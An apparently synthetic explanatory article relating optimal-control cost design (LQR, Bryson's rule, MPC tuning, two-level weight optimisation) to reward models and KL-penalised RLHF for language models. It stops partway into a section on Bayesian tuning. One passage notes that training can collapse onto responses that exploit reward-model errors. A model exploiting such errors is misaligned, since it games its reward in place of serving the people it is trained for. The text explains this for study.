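# What optimal control engineering knows about specifying and tuning objectives

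## Cost functions in control and reward models in language-model training

Optimal control is a branch of engineering in which a designer writes a formula that scores a machine's behaviour over time, then computes the controller with the best score. The formula, called a cost function, adds up errors and effort, so lower scores are better. Refineries, missile autopilots and the landing guidance of reusable rockets use such controllers. Much of the designer's judgement goes into choosing which errors to count and how heavily to weigh each one against the effort of removing it.

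Developers of large language models do something similar when they train a model on a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better. No one can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, so the reward often comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which developers fit to people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

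Optimal control has a longer record than reward modeling. Rudolf Kalman published his founding work on linear-quadratic optimal control in 1960, according to the historical paper *Kalman 1960*. Engineers have since had more than sixty years to learn how to choose the numbers in a cost function and when to distrust the resulting controller. Whether that experience helps with reward models depends on how closely the two problems resemble each other, which takes a little mathematics on both sides to see.

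### The linear-quadratic regulator

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes its future motion. For a cart on a track, the state is the cart's position and velocity. The input u is whatever the controller can set, here the force on the cart. The dynamics are linear when the rate of change of the state, written x′, is a linear function of both:

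x′ = Ax + Bu

The matrices A and B describe the machine, and the engineer knows them from physics or measurement. A policy, or control law, is the rule that turns the current state into an input.

The quadratic cost adds up two penalties over all future time:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The desired state is zero, so x measures how far the system is from where it should be. The state weight Q sets how much each deviation counts, and the input weight R sets how much control effort counts. When both matrices are diagonal, the cost is a weighted sum of squares. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, a chapter of Bernard Friedland's textbook *Control System Design*, explains that without the effort term, the calculation is liable to call for signals larger than the motor or valve can produce. The hardware then stays at its maximum, and a system that was stable in the calculation may be unstable in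 practice.

The policy that minimises this cost is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It has the form u = −Kx, where the matrix K is the gain, and it comes from the algebraic Riccati equation:

AᵀP + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹BᵀP = 0, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP

The unknown here is the matrix P, and it has a concrete meaning: xᵀPx is the lowest total cost anyone can achieve starting from state x. *Linear Quadratic Control*, a chapter of a University of Twente course text, proves this by completing the square. If P solves the equation, then every input that brings the state to zero from a starting point x₀ has the cost

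J = x₀ᵀPx₀ + ∫ (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) dt

The first term depends only on the starting point. The second is never negative, and it is zero exactly when u = −Kx. So no other input does better, provided u = −Kx brings the state to zero.

A controller can minimise its cost function and still be useless if that function leaves out unstable motion. For example, the state of the system x′ = x + u grows without limit when no control is applied. If the cost function penalises only u², the optimal policy is u = 0, which has zero cost but lets the state grow. Engineers avoid this either by choosing the state weight Q so that every unstable motion adds to the cost, or by allowing only inputs that bring the state to zero. Under the second rule, the optimal policy for this system is u = −2x.

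LQR also assumes that the controller can read the whole state, which is rarely possible in practice. *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a laboratory magnetic-levitation rig whose sensors measure two of the three state components, and a propeller arm whose sensors measure only the angle. Engineers therefore use an estimator, a model that runs alongside the machine and reconstructs the unmeasured components from the measured ones.

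### Why only the ratio of the weights matters

The smallest example has one state and one input, with x′ = u. Engineers call it the single integrator. Let the cost be the integral of qx² + ru², and write k for √(q/r). Then

qx² + ru² = r(u + kx)² − d/dt (rk x²)

as one can check by multiplying out and using x′ = u. Integrating from now to infinity gives J = rk x₀² plus the integral of r(u + kx)², so the best policy is u = −kx with k = √(q/r). The Riccati equation leads to the same place: with A = 0 and B = 1 it shrinks to q − P²/r = 0, so P = √(qr) and K = P/r = √(q/r).

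The gain is 2 when q = 4 and r = 1, and it is still 2 when q = 400 and r = 100. The second cost is a hundred times larger for every possible behaviour, but it produces the same controller. Multiplying any cost function by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour has the lowest cost. Boisgérault's *Optimal Control* teaches students the rule that only the relative values of q and r matter.

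The ratio q/r sets the compromise between error and control effort. Under u = −kx, the state decays as x₀e^(−kt), so the integral of the squared error is x₀²/(2k) and the integral of the squared input is kx₀²/2. Their product is x₀⁴/4 for any gain k, so halving one doubles the other. Because k is the square root of q/r, an engineer who wants the system to settle twice as fast has to raise q/r fourfold.

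### A cart pushed by a force

Now take a cart of unit mass on a frictionless track. Its position is x₁, its velocity is x₂, and the force u is its acceleration:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u

This is the double integrator. Put a weight q₁ on position, q₂ on velocity and r on force, so that the cost is the integral of q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + ru². P is a symmetric two-by-two matrix. Call its diagonal entries a and c and its off-diagonal entry b. The Riccati equation then splits into three ordinary equations:

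- q₁ − b²/r = 0
- a − bc/r = 0
- 2b + q₂ − c²/r = 0

The first gives b = √(q₁r), and the third then gives c = √(r(q₂ + 2b)). The gain is K = (b/r, c/r), so the policy is u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ with

k₁ = √(q₁/r)

k₂ = √(q₂/r + 2k₁)

Two published examples agree. *Linear Quadratic Control* sets all three weights to one and obtains the gains 1 and √3. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* sets the velocity weight to zero and the input weight to 1/c² for the small moving mass inside an accelerometer, and obtains the gains c and √(2c).

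Under this policy, the cart moves as if a spring of stiffness k₁ and a damper of strength k₂ tied it to the target. The position weight sets the spring's stiffness. The damper's strength depends on both state weights because a stiffer spring needs more damping, which is why 2k₁ appears under the root. The controller damps the motion even with no weight on velocity. The cart overshoots the target if the damping ratio, k₂/(2√k₁), is below 1, but a cart released from rest does not overshoot if the ratio is 1 or above.

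| q₁ | q₂ | r | k₁ | k₂ | Damping ratio | Overshoot after release from rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.8% |

Weights are awkward to handle even in a problem this small. The last two rows have the same velocity weight, yet the overshoot grows about sevenfold because the position weight changed. A weight's effect depends on the other weights and on the machine, so engineers rely on practice and rules of thumb to choose weights.

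### Model predictive control

LQR cannot enforce a hard limit, such as the largest force a motor can deliver or a wall at the end of the track, but model predictive control (MPC) can. At each time step, the controller uses the model to predict the motion from the latest measurement over a finite horizon, and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of inputs that stays within the limits. It applies only the first input, then measures again and repeats the search. *Linear quadratic and model predictive control* (Johansson, 2018) traces the method to chemical plants, where Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker of Shell Oil developed a version for distillation columns in 1973. By 1999 there were more than 4,500 documented applications. Early controllers acted every few minutes and needed a dedicated computer, while cheap embedded chips now solve the problem every few milliseconds. MPC still needs a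 cost, commonly the same quadratic one, so engineers must still choose its weights, but they no longer have to rely on those weights to keep the system within its limits.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in y. The distribution π is the model's policy.

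*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the standard RLHF procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by reinforcement learning, sampling its responses, scoring them with the reward model and making high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is necessary.

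Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The data point records only that the rater prefers the first. Developers ask for choices rather than scores because a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

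Turning choices into numbers takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, y), a quantity unrelated to the input weight r above, and that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a reward gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of noisy choice in which the rater perceives each reward plus a random error and picks the larger sum. The logistic formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a longer right tail.

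The reward model is a network, usually a language model adapted to output a single number. Developers train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

averaged over the data. If the network scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13; if it scores it 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the network ranks wrongly. Only differences within a prompt enter the loss, so the data leave part of the reward undetermined.

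Zhao presents the Bradley-Terry model only as a tractable approximation. Real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions and disagreement between raters, and the formula reduces all of this to one number per response. Control engineers adopted the quadratic cost for much the same reason, because it was solvable, without assuming that it matched what passengers or refinery owners care about.

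### Reward minus beta times KL

Developers do not simply maximise the reward. They subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the instruction-following model from the first step. For each prompt the objective is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of response, and its scores are least trustworthy far from them. Without the penalty, Zhao warns, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them.

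This objective has an exact optimum:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhao proves it with a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter route is to substitute π_opt into the objective, which then becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π_opt. The LQR cost has the same structure, with a constant plus a penalty for any departure from the optimal policy.

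Suppose the reference model gives the polite reply to the professor a probability of 0.2 and the rude one 0.8, no other responses are possible, and the polite reply's reward is 1 point higher. The optimum then gives the polite reply a probability of 0.40 when β = 1, 0.65 when β = 0.5, and 0.9998 when β = 0.1. A very large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Doubling both β and every reward doesn't change the optimum, because they enter the formula only through the quotient r(x, y)/β, just as the gain of the single integrator depended only on q/r.

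Nobody can compute the optimum directly for a real model, because there are too many possible responses. With the Llama 3 models' vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of a hundred tokens. Developers instead approach the optimum by repeatedly sampling responses and making small updates to the model, often with proximal policy optimisation. They can also solve the formula for the reward, which gives β log(π_opt/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

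### How the two settings line up

Zeng and colleagues themselves pair the state with the prompt and the action with the response. The remaining correspondences follow from the formulas.

| Control | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| State x | Prompt |
| Input u | Response |
| Policy u = −Kx | Probability distribution over responses |
| Cost, minimised | Reward minus β times KL, maximised |
| Weights in Q and R | Parameters of the reward model, and β |
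| Input weight as the price of effort | β as the price of leaving the reference model |
| Riccati equation, solved exactly | Sampling and gradient updates, approximate |

The input weight and β both restrain the optimiser, but they pull it toward different defaults. A cart with zero input coasts, whereas a language model trained with a very large β stays close to its reference model, which already writes fluent answers. The choice of reference model therefore shapes the result in a way that zero input does not.

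The most obvious difference is size. The cart's cost function has three weights, which set the penalties on position error, speed and force, and only their two independent ratios matter. A reward model commonly has billions of parameters. Machine-learning researchers also call these weights, but no one sets them by hand, and no single one represents politeness or accuracy. An engineer can change the penalty on speed by editing one number, whereas a developer who wants the reward to depend less on length has to change the data, add a separate term or retrain.

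The other large difference is that control engineers have a physical model. The matrices A and B let them predict what a policy will do before anyone builds the machine, and they can judge separately how bad that outcome would be. Language-model training has no comparable model. The dynamics of the text itself are trivial, since each new token is added to the text so far, but no equation describes what a reader will do with the answer. A rater who compares two pieces of medical advice has to guess the consequences and judge them at once, and the reward model learns only from the combined judgment.

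## How control engineers choose cost weights

A quadratic cost only approximates what the designer wants, in a form that can be solved, so engineers judge the resulting controller against a list of requirements for the finished machine. *Modern Control Design* (Tewari, 2002) lists such requirements for a flexible bomber recovering from a pitch disturbance. The normal acceleration must stay within 2 m/s² and the pitch rate within 0.03 rad/s, the motion must settle in less than 5 s, and neither the elevator nor the canard may move more than 0.1 rad. These requirements are not themselves weights, and Tewari found weights that met them by trial and error. Wolfram's manual for its control software still tells users that they will reach a good design iteratively.

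### Bryson's rule and the tuning loop

The usual first guess is Bryson's rule, after the control engineer Arthur Bryson. For every variable in the cost, the engineer decides on the largest acceptable value and sets the weight to one over its square:

qᵢ = 1/(largest acceptable xᵢ)²

rⱼ = 1/(largest acceptable uⱼ)²

Each term of the cost then equals 1 when its variable reaches its limit. Hespanha notes in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control* that this scaling matters most when the variables have very different units. A position error of 0.5 m contributes 0.25 to an unscaled cost, but the same error in millimetres contributes 250,000. Under Bryson's rule it contributes 1 in either unit. Some software separates scaling from weight tuning. *Tune Weights*, a page in MathWorks' model predictive control manual, tells users to fix a scale factor for every input and output first, then hold those factors constant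 while adjusting the weights.

The rule starts from limits but doesn't enforce them. The cost adds up squared values over time, so the optimal policy may exceed a limit briefly or stay far below it throughout. The engineer therefore solves the Riccati equation for the gain, simulates the controlled machine, compares the result with the requirements, changes a weight and repeats the process. According to *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, a designer can try a dozen or more pairs of weighting matrices in a few hours and keep the best. That estimate is decades old, and the computing now takes seconds. The lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)* describe LQR as a recipe for carrying out a design. Each controller is "optimal" only for the cost used in that trial, which the engineer may soon discard.

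### Tuning the cart

Take the unit-mass cart again, at rest 0.5 m from its target. Suppose the largest acceptable position error is 0.5 m, the largest acceptable speed is 1 m/s and the largest force is 2 N. Bryson's rule gives q₁ = 4, q₂ = 1 and r = 0.25, and the gain formulas for the cart then give

k₁ = √(4/0.25) = 4

k₂ = √(1/0.25 + 2·4) = 3.46

The first push is 4 × 0.5 = 2 N, exactly the limit, because Bryson's rule makes k₁ = √(q₁/r) equal to the largest allowed force divided by the largest allowed position error. The cart comes within 1 cm of the target (2 percent of its starting offset) after 2.17 s and stays there.

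Now suppose the cart must settle within 2 s. The engineer halves r to reduce the penalty on force. In simulation, this shortens the settling time only from 2.17 s to 2.09 s and raises the first push to 2.83 N, so the cart still settles too slowly and the push now exceeds the force limit as well. A common rule of thumb, which estimates settling time as 4 divided by the rate at which the motion decays, predicts a larger improvement, from 2.3 s to 1.8 s.

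It is better to change the velocity weight, q₂. In the first simulation the cart never went faster than 0.40 m/s, far below the acceptable 1 m/s, so the cost function penalized speed more than necessary. With r back at 0.25 and q₂ lowered to 0.45, the cart settles in 1.81 s with the same 2 N push, though it overshoots by nearly a centimetre.

| q₁ | q₂ | r | k₁ | k₂ | Largest force | Settling time | Overshoot |
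|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 N | 2.17 s | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 5.66 | 4.39 | 2.83 N | 2.09 s | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.00 N | 1.81 s | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 5.77 | 3.75 | 2.89 N | 1.50 s | 2.0% |

If the cart must settle within 1.5 s, the last row of the table is about the best that any weights can do, and it needs 2.9 N. Tuning the weights has exposed a conflict between the force limit and the settling time that it can't remove, so someone has to buy a stronger motor, accept a slower cart or give up the linear policy. A nonlinear policy could cover the distance in 1 s by pushing at 2 N for half a second and then braking at 2 N for another half second, but a linear policy uses its full force only at the first instant.

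The tuning loop also depends on a complete list of requirements. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström re-examine a textbook controller for an aircraft flying through gusts. The first design left a resonance near 1.5 rad/s, so the textbook put extra weight on the two states involved, which greatly improved the response to gusts at that frequency. Bernhardsson and Åström then checked how far the real aircraft could depart from the model. They found that a 5 percent change in its response to the control input would make the second design unstable, a problem that the gust response did not reveal.

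### Penalising something other than the raw state

A state often contains quantities that nobody cares about individually. Engineers then define an output z = Gx that does matter and penalise zᵀz, which amounts to setting Q = GᵀG. Hespanha treats this output as the designer's choice, separate from what the sensors measure. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* gives the example of a house with one heater and two temperature errors, x₁ near the heater and x₂ far from it, perhaps downstairs and upstairs. One heater can't hold both temperatures at their targets, so the cost penalises (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂)², with c₁ much larger than c₂ in the daytime and much smaller at night. The designer chooses only c₁ and c₂, which have an everyday meaning, and these determine all of Q, including the off-diagonal entries c₁c₂ that few people would have guessed directly.

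A related trick from Bernhardsson and Åström is to penalise (x₁′ + αx₁)². The term is zero when x₁ decays exponentially at rate α, so the penalty pulls the system toward that motion.

Some requirements call for extra states. If a steady headwind pushes the cart with 0.4 N, the cart under the policy with k₁ = 4 comes to rest 0.1 m from the target, where the controller's push balances the wind. The engineer can remove this error by adding a state whose rate of change is the position error and giving it a weight. The new state keeps growing while any error remains, and the force grows with it until the error is gone. The new weight also raises the gains on position and velocity, so the engineer has to repeat the tuning.

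Engineers can also make a weight depend on frequency. They may want to discourage rapid changes of force more than slow ones, because the model is least reliable for fast motion. Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979), in *Optimal Linear Control*, describe placing a simple filter between the controller's command v and the actual input u:

u′ = −au + av

The cost function now penalises v instead of u. Since v = u + u′/a, an input that oscillates at frequency ω is penalised 1 + ω²/a² times as much as a slow input of the same size. This factor is 2 at ω = a and 101 at ω = 10a. However, the system also has smaller stability margins at the actuator, so a smaller departure from the model can make it unstable.

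### Starting from the motion the designer wants

Lowering the force weight r did little for the cart's settling time because the state weights limit how fast the cart can settle. With q₁ = 4 and q₂ = 1, reaching 2 s by lowering r alone would take a first push of nearly 20 N. Once r is small, the cart's motion combines two decaying exponentials. As r tends to zero, one of them becomes arbitrarily fast, but the other approaches a decay rate of √(q₁/q₂), here 2 per second. At that rate an error takes 1.96 s to shrink to 2 percent, however strong the motor. Lowering r further only brings the cart closer to the motion set by the ratio of the state weights.

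Honeywell engineers turned this property into a design method in a programme for the US Office of Naval Research that began in 1974. In their final report, Harvey and colleagues explain that optimal control had promised automatic design since about 1960, but with few exceptions practising engineers had kept their older methods, partly because it was unclear how to select Q and R. They show that, for a system with n states and one input, n numbers describe every optimal controller of this kind. These are r and the n − 1 modes, or natural motions, that remain finite as r tends to zero. For the cart, these are r and the single rate √(q₁/q₂). An engineer who knows which modes the machine should have can therefore work backwards to the state weights, and then has only r to tune.

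With several inputs, the designer can also choose much of how each mode spreads across the states. Harvey, Stein and Doyle (1977), in *Optimal Linear Control (Characterization of Multi-Input Systems)*, did this for the sideways motion of the F-4 fighter, with six states and two inputs, rudder and aileron. They took the desired modes from the US military's handling specification. The rolling motion should decay at a rate of 4 per second and appear in the roll rate but not in the sideslip. The swaying oscillation known as Dutch roll should not appear in the roll rate or the bank angle. Not every combination is physically possible, so they used the nearest achievable one for each mode. They also set the relative speeds of the two actuators. That left a single number, ρ, which multiplies the whole input weight. They lowered it until the actuators were about as fast as the aircraft's hydraulics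 allowed, and by then the unwanted coupling between roll and sideslip had almost vanished.

The method suits aircraft because pilots and test programmes have established which motions are good. The designer of an unfamiliar machine may not know which modes to specify, and *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* gives that as a reason for minimising a cost in the first place. The machine also matches the chosen modes exactly only in the limit, so the engineer still has to simulate its behaviour at any practical ρ.

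### The Princeton helicopter study

A more ambitious approach lets an optimisation choose the weights. Born and Kai (1975), in *Optimal Control Theory (OWEM) Applied to a Helicopter in the Hover and Approach Phase*, tried this at Princeton University on a model of a hovering CH-54B, a heavy-lift helicopter. They thought optimal control had moved most of the difficulty of designing a complicated system into the choice of weights, without reducing it. They considered inverse-square weights only an initial estimate. Engineers often struggled to name the largest acceptable value of every variable, and had no particular reason to leave the off-diagonal entries at zero.

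An optimiser that can choose the weights in its own cost will set them all to zero, because the cost is then zero whatever the helicopter does. The Princeton method prevents this by fixing the determinants of the weight matrices Q and R, which measure each matrix's overall size. It then selects the matrices by optimising the total damping, which is the sum of the decay rates of all the motions. The resulting Q is inversely proportional to the covariance of the outputs, so a variable that fluctuates widely gets a small weight. This resembles Bryson's rule, but uses typical fluctuations instead of acceptable limits. The designer chooses only the ratio of the two determinants, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and control effort.

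For comparison, Born and Kai also weighted the forward-and-back motion by hand in ten different ways. Several of their weights look strange, but the units explain them. For instance, the weight of 3,280 on pitch angle is the square of the number of degrees in a radian, so one degree of pitch counts as much as one foot of position error.

No single value of the parameter met both requirements. Limiting the helicopter's acceleration required a value of about 800, while a fast enough response in pitch required about 3,200. Born and Kai resolved this by scaling the weights on position, velocity, pitch angle and pitch rate in the ratio 1:1:4:4, which they found by trial and error after first trying 1:1:4:1. They still recommended the method as a quick start for complicated systems, which seems fair. But it treats all errors as equally important unless someone adjusts the weights, and how much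 pitching a pilot will accept can't be derived from the helicopter's equations or the statistics of gusts.

### Weights and horizons in model predictive control

MPC adds more settings, and their effects overlap. *Tuning Guidelines for Model-Predictive Control* (Alhajeri and Soroush, 2021) reviews the published advice. The cost functions it considers penalise each output's distance from a reference path and each change in an input from one time step to the next. Penalising changes rather than the input itself lets a valve stay at whatever opening the process needs without a continuing penalty. A heavier weight on changes, or a reference path that approaches the target more gradually, makes the controller gentler and slower. A longer control horizon, which is the number of future input moves the controller may choose freely, makes the controller more aggressive and less tolerant of model errors.

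The prediction horizon sets how far ahead the controller adds up the cost. It must exceed the delay before an input has any effect, since otherwise the present input changes none of the predictions. Above that minimum, changing the horizon still changes the policy, even when every weight stays the same. For example, if a system's next state is x + u and each squared future state and squared input has a weight of 1, the controller applies an input of −0.5x with a one-step horizon, −0.6x with two steps, −0.615x with three, and −0.618x with an unlimited horizon. A controller with a shorter horizon corrects errors less firmly because its sum leaves out the cost those errors add later.

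A terminal cost, an extra weight on the last predicted state, can compensate for a short horizon. In this example, raising the weight on the final state from 1 to 1.618 gives the one-step controller the input −0.618x. In general, the right terminal weight is the matrix P from the Riccati equation, because xᵀPx is the lowest cost of everything after the horizon, at least while no hard limit interferes. Without a terminal cost, lengthening the horizon after tuning the weights changes the controller, so the engineer may have to tune again.

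Published guidelines for tuning model predictive control (MPC) differ. Among those that Alhajeri and Soroush review, some recommend a control horizon of one or two moves, others three to five, and others as many moves as there are prediction steps. Many set all the tracking weights to 1 and all the input-change weights to a common value, the move suppression factor. Alhajeri and Soroush point out that this simplifies tuning but gives up some of the control quality that MPC can deliver. Formulas that calculate the weights from a simple process model gave fast responses with little overshoot in tests, but performed unsatisfactorily when the plant changed over time or the model was very poor.

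### Why a few scaled weights are manageable

Trying three values for each of the cart's two independent weight ratios takes nine simulations. The same search over the F-4 problem's twelve independent parameters would take 531,441. Engineers avoid this by fixing most of the parameters from outside knowledge, such as the largest acceptable values in Bryson's rule or the modes in a handling specification, and then varying the one or two that remain.

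Physical scaling also helps engineers decide what to change after a failure. The first guess for the cart was wrong, but each weight applied to a quantity the engineer could plot, so the engineer could tell from the plot of speed that the velocity weight was the one to change. A reward model's parameters can't be diagnosed this way because they have no units and no largest acceptable value. The coefficient β is the exception because it is a single number, and developers can try a range of values for it much as a control engineer does for r.

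## The cost that is optimised and the standard by which the result is judged

Every controller in the cart's tuning table was optimal for its own weights, so comparing their costs did not help the engineer decide which one to build. The engineer chose by settling time, force and overshoot. A cost function therefore has a different purpose from an acceptance standard, even when the same person writes both. The computer uses the cost to compute a policy, which the engineer then judges against the standard before deciding whether to use it. Control engineers have argued since the 1960s about whether one formula can serve both purposes.

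### The cost as a design parameter

Engineers noticed the difference between the cost a controller optimises and the standard by which they judge it almost as soon as computers could solve the Riccati equation quickly. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, describe designers who tried one performance index (their term for a cost function) after another until a controller looked good. In such work, they write, "the real criterion of performance is judgment applied during the 'cut-and-try' procedure." They cite Reynolds and Rynaski, who wrote in 1963 that they chose the weights partly on physical grounds and partly by trial.

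Obermayer and Muckler called the choice of cost function arbitrary and subjective. A cost function gives each behaviour a single number, and they thought this was a poor way to express the many things people want from even a simple system. They argued that it might therefore be pointless to work hard for a controller that is best only in one narrow sense. They went on to study the costs that human operators might be minimising.

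In the textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, Friedland concedes that minimising a quadratic cost is "rarely the true design objective". Designers often cannot express the true objective mathematically, and when they can, solving for the best controller is usually all but impossible. Friedland tells them not to feel guilty about settling for a cost that a computer can handle.

Other engineers had proposed quadratic optimal control for holding an industrial plant near its steady operating point. In *Good, bad, or optimal?* (1971), Rosenbrock and McMorran argued that such control is usually not feasible, and that it can have serious defects even when it is feasible.

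Ben Recht of Berkeley has revived the argument for people who come to control from machine learning. *At least it's an ethos?* (Recht, 2026) disputes the ambitious claim that the right cost function, combined with Bayesian updating, is a universal recipe for decisions. He argues that only small problems can be solved exactly, so people approximate and can't be sure they are solving the problem they wrote down. He is more sympathetic to a modest view that treats the cost as a design aid, since an engineer with several feedback loops would rather adjust a Q and an R than a few dozen unrelated gains. But he thinks that minimising cost alone produces "cheap, fragile garbage", and that robustness comes from years of simulation and pilot programmes. An earlier lecture, *Maximum Principles* (2026), describes the designer's job as finding an optimisation problem "close enough to what you really want".

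Recht makes two separate objections. The cost may leave out something that matters, or the optimiser may fail to minimise the cost it is given. Better values fix only the first problem, because the second can arise even when the cost is exactly right.

### Where the cost is the goal

Money and fuel are things people want to save for their own sake, unlike a weighted sum of squared position and squared force. In economic model predictive control, the controller minimises the plant's running cost instead of its distance from a set point. A heating controller might minimise the electricity bill at hourly prices, with a hard limit that keeps the rooms above 19°C. The prices serve as the weights, so nobody has to tune them, and any reduction in the controller's objective is an equal saving in money. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema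 and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between energy consumption, which engineers can compute from recorded data, and comfort, for which they may struggle to write a formula.

Even when the electricity bill is the right standard for judging the controller, it can be the wrong cost for the controller to minimise. The bill can serve as the whole cost here only because the temperature limit protects comfort. Wear on the heat pump and noise at night have no effect on the controller's choices unless someone adds them to the cost or limits them. The controller also minimises the bill only over its planning horizon. With a six-hour horizon, it won't buy cheap heat for an expensive period that begins in seven hours, and an hour later the cheap rate may have ended.

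### Choosing weights as a two-level problem

Write θ for the list of weights and C(θ) for the cost they define. At the inner level, the planner computes a policy π(θ) by minimising C(θ) with whatever model, horizon and algorithm it has. At the outer level, the engineer chooses the weights by a separate criterion L, applied to the behaviour that results:

best θ = the θ that minimises L(π(θ))

The criterion L can be a formula, a set of tests or a person's verdict. It applies to the real machine, or the best available simulation of it, over the whole task. Manual tuning is a slow way of solving this problem, with the list of requirements as L.

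When L is itself a cost of the same form, one might expect the best θ to be the true weights. That is guaranteed only if the planner solves the true problem exactly. Take the system from the discussion of horizons, whose next state is x + u, with a true weight of 1 on every squared state and input. A one-step planner that puts the weight w on the next state applies

u = −wx/(1 + w)

Raising w from 1 to 1.618 corrects for the short horizon, as before, and lowers the true cost over all future time from 0.667x² to 0.618x², the lowest any policy can achieve.

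If the motor delivers only half the input that the planner's model assumes, the best w rises to 3.56, which lowers the true cost from 1.86x² to 1.56x². The larger weight makes up for the planner's short horizon and faulty model, and doesn't reflect any change in how much the designer cares about error and effort.

### Costs that compensate for a planner's mistakes

Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, found the same effect in simulated driving. Their true cost was a weighted sum of penalties, such as those for collisions, leaving the road and missing a target speed. The planner planned 5 time steps ahead, while the task lasted 15 or 20. For each of three traffic scenes, an evolutionary search tested 85 sets of weights by running the planner through the whole scene with each set and scoring the drive with the true weights. It kept the set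 with the best score.

In the first scene, the robot car was behind a slower one. With the true cost, it slowed down and stayed in its lane, because crossing the lane line added cost immediately while most of the benefit of going faster came after the fifth step. The best substitute cost penalised staying in the centre of that lane. With that cost, the car overtook, and the true cost of the drive was 86 percent lower.

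In the second scene, the car had to move right, but another car was in the way. The planner improves a first guess by small steps, and those steps never led to braking and letting the other car pass. The search found weights with a higher penalty for being far from the right lane and a lower penalty for collisions. With these weights, the car braked and merged, and the true cost fell by 24 percent.

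In the third scene, a slow driver straddled two lanes and was equally likely to choose either. The planner didn't account for later learning which lane the driver chose, so it slowed down and picked a lane arbitrarily. With a weaker penalty on the lane line and a stronger one on lost speed, the car kept its speed until the other driver had chosen, which lowered the true cost by 49 percent.

The weights that work best in a planner depend on the planner as well as the goal, so they are not a direct statement of the designers' values. The second substitute cost does not mean its designers cared less about crashes, because the outer criterion still counted collisions at full weight.

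A terminal cost is the usual remedy for a short horizon, so Jain and colleagues tested one in the first scene. The terminal cost alone lowered the true cost by 60 percent, and combining it with the substitute cost lowered the true cost by 80 percent. They call the two methods complementary, but the substitute cost alone lowered the true cost by 86 percent, so the figures don't show that adding a terminal cost to it helps.

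They also added a random crosswind that was missing from the planner's model. New weights brought the true cost close to what it had been without wind. However, the search could compensate for the model's error only because the outer level had access to the true dynamics and tried every candidate set of weights in the wind.

Tuned weights can also overfit the starting positions used to tune them. On 24 new starting positions, weights tuned on a single start beat the true cost in the first two scenes. In the third, weights tuned on fewer than five starts often did worse than the true cost, and only those tuned on more than five beat it consistently. *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (2025) applies the same two-level design to models of muscle-driven bodies.

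### Bayesian optimisation on a balancing robot

On a real machine, each evaluation of L is an experiment that takes time. In *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016) ran two-minute trials on a robot arm that balances a pole. They scored every trial with fixed "performance weights" and used separate, adjustable "design weights" in the LQR calculation. The two sets started out equal, which would have been the best choice if the linear model had been perfect.

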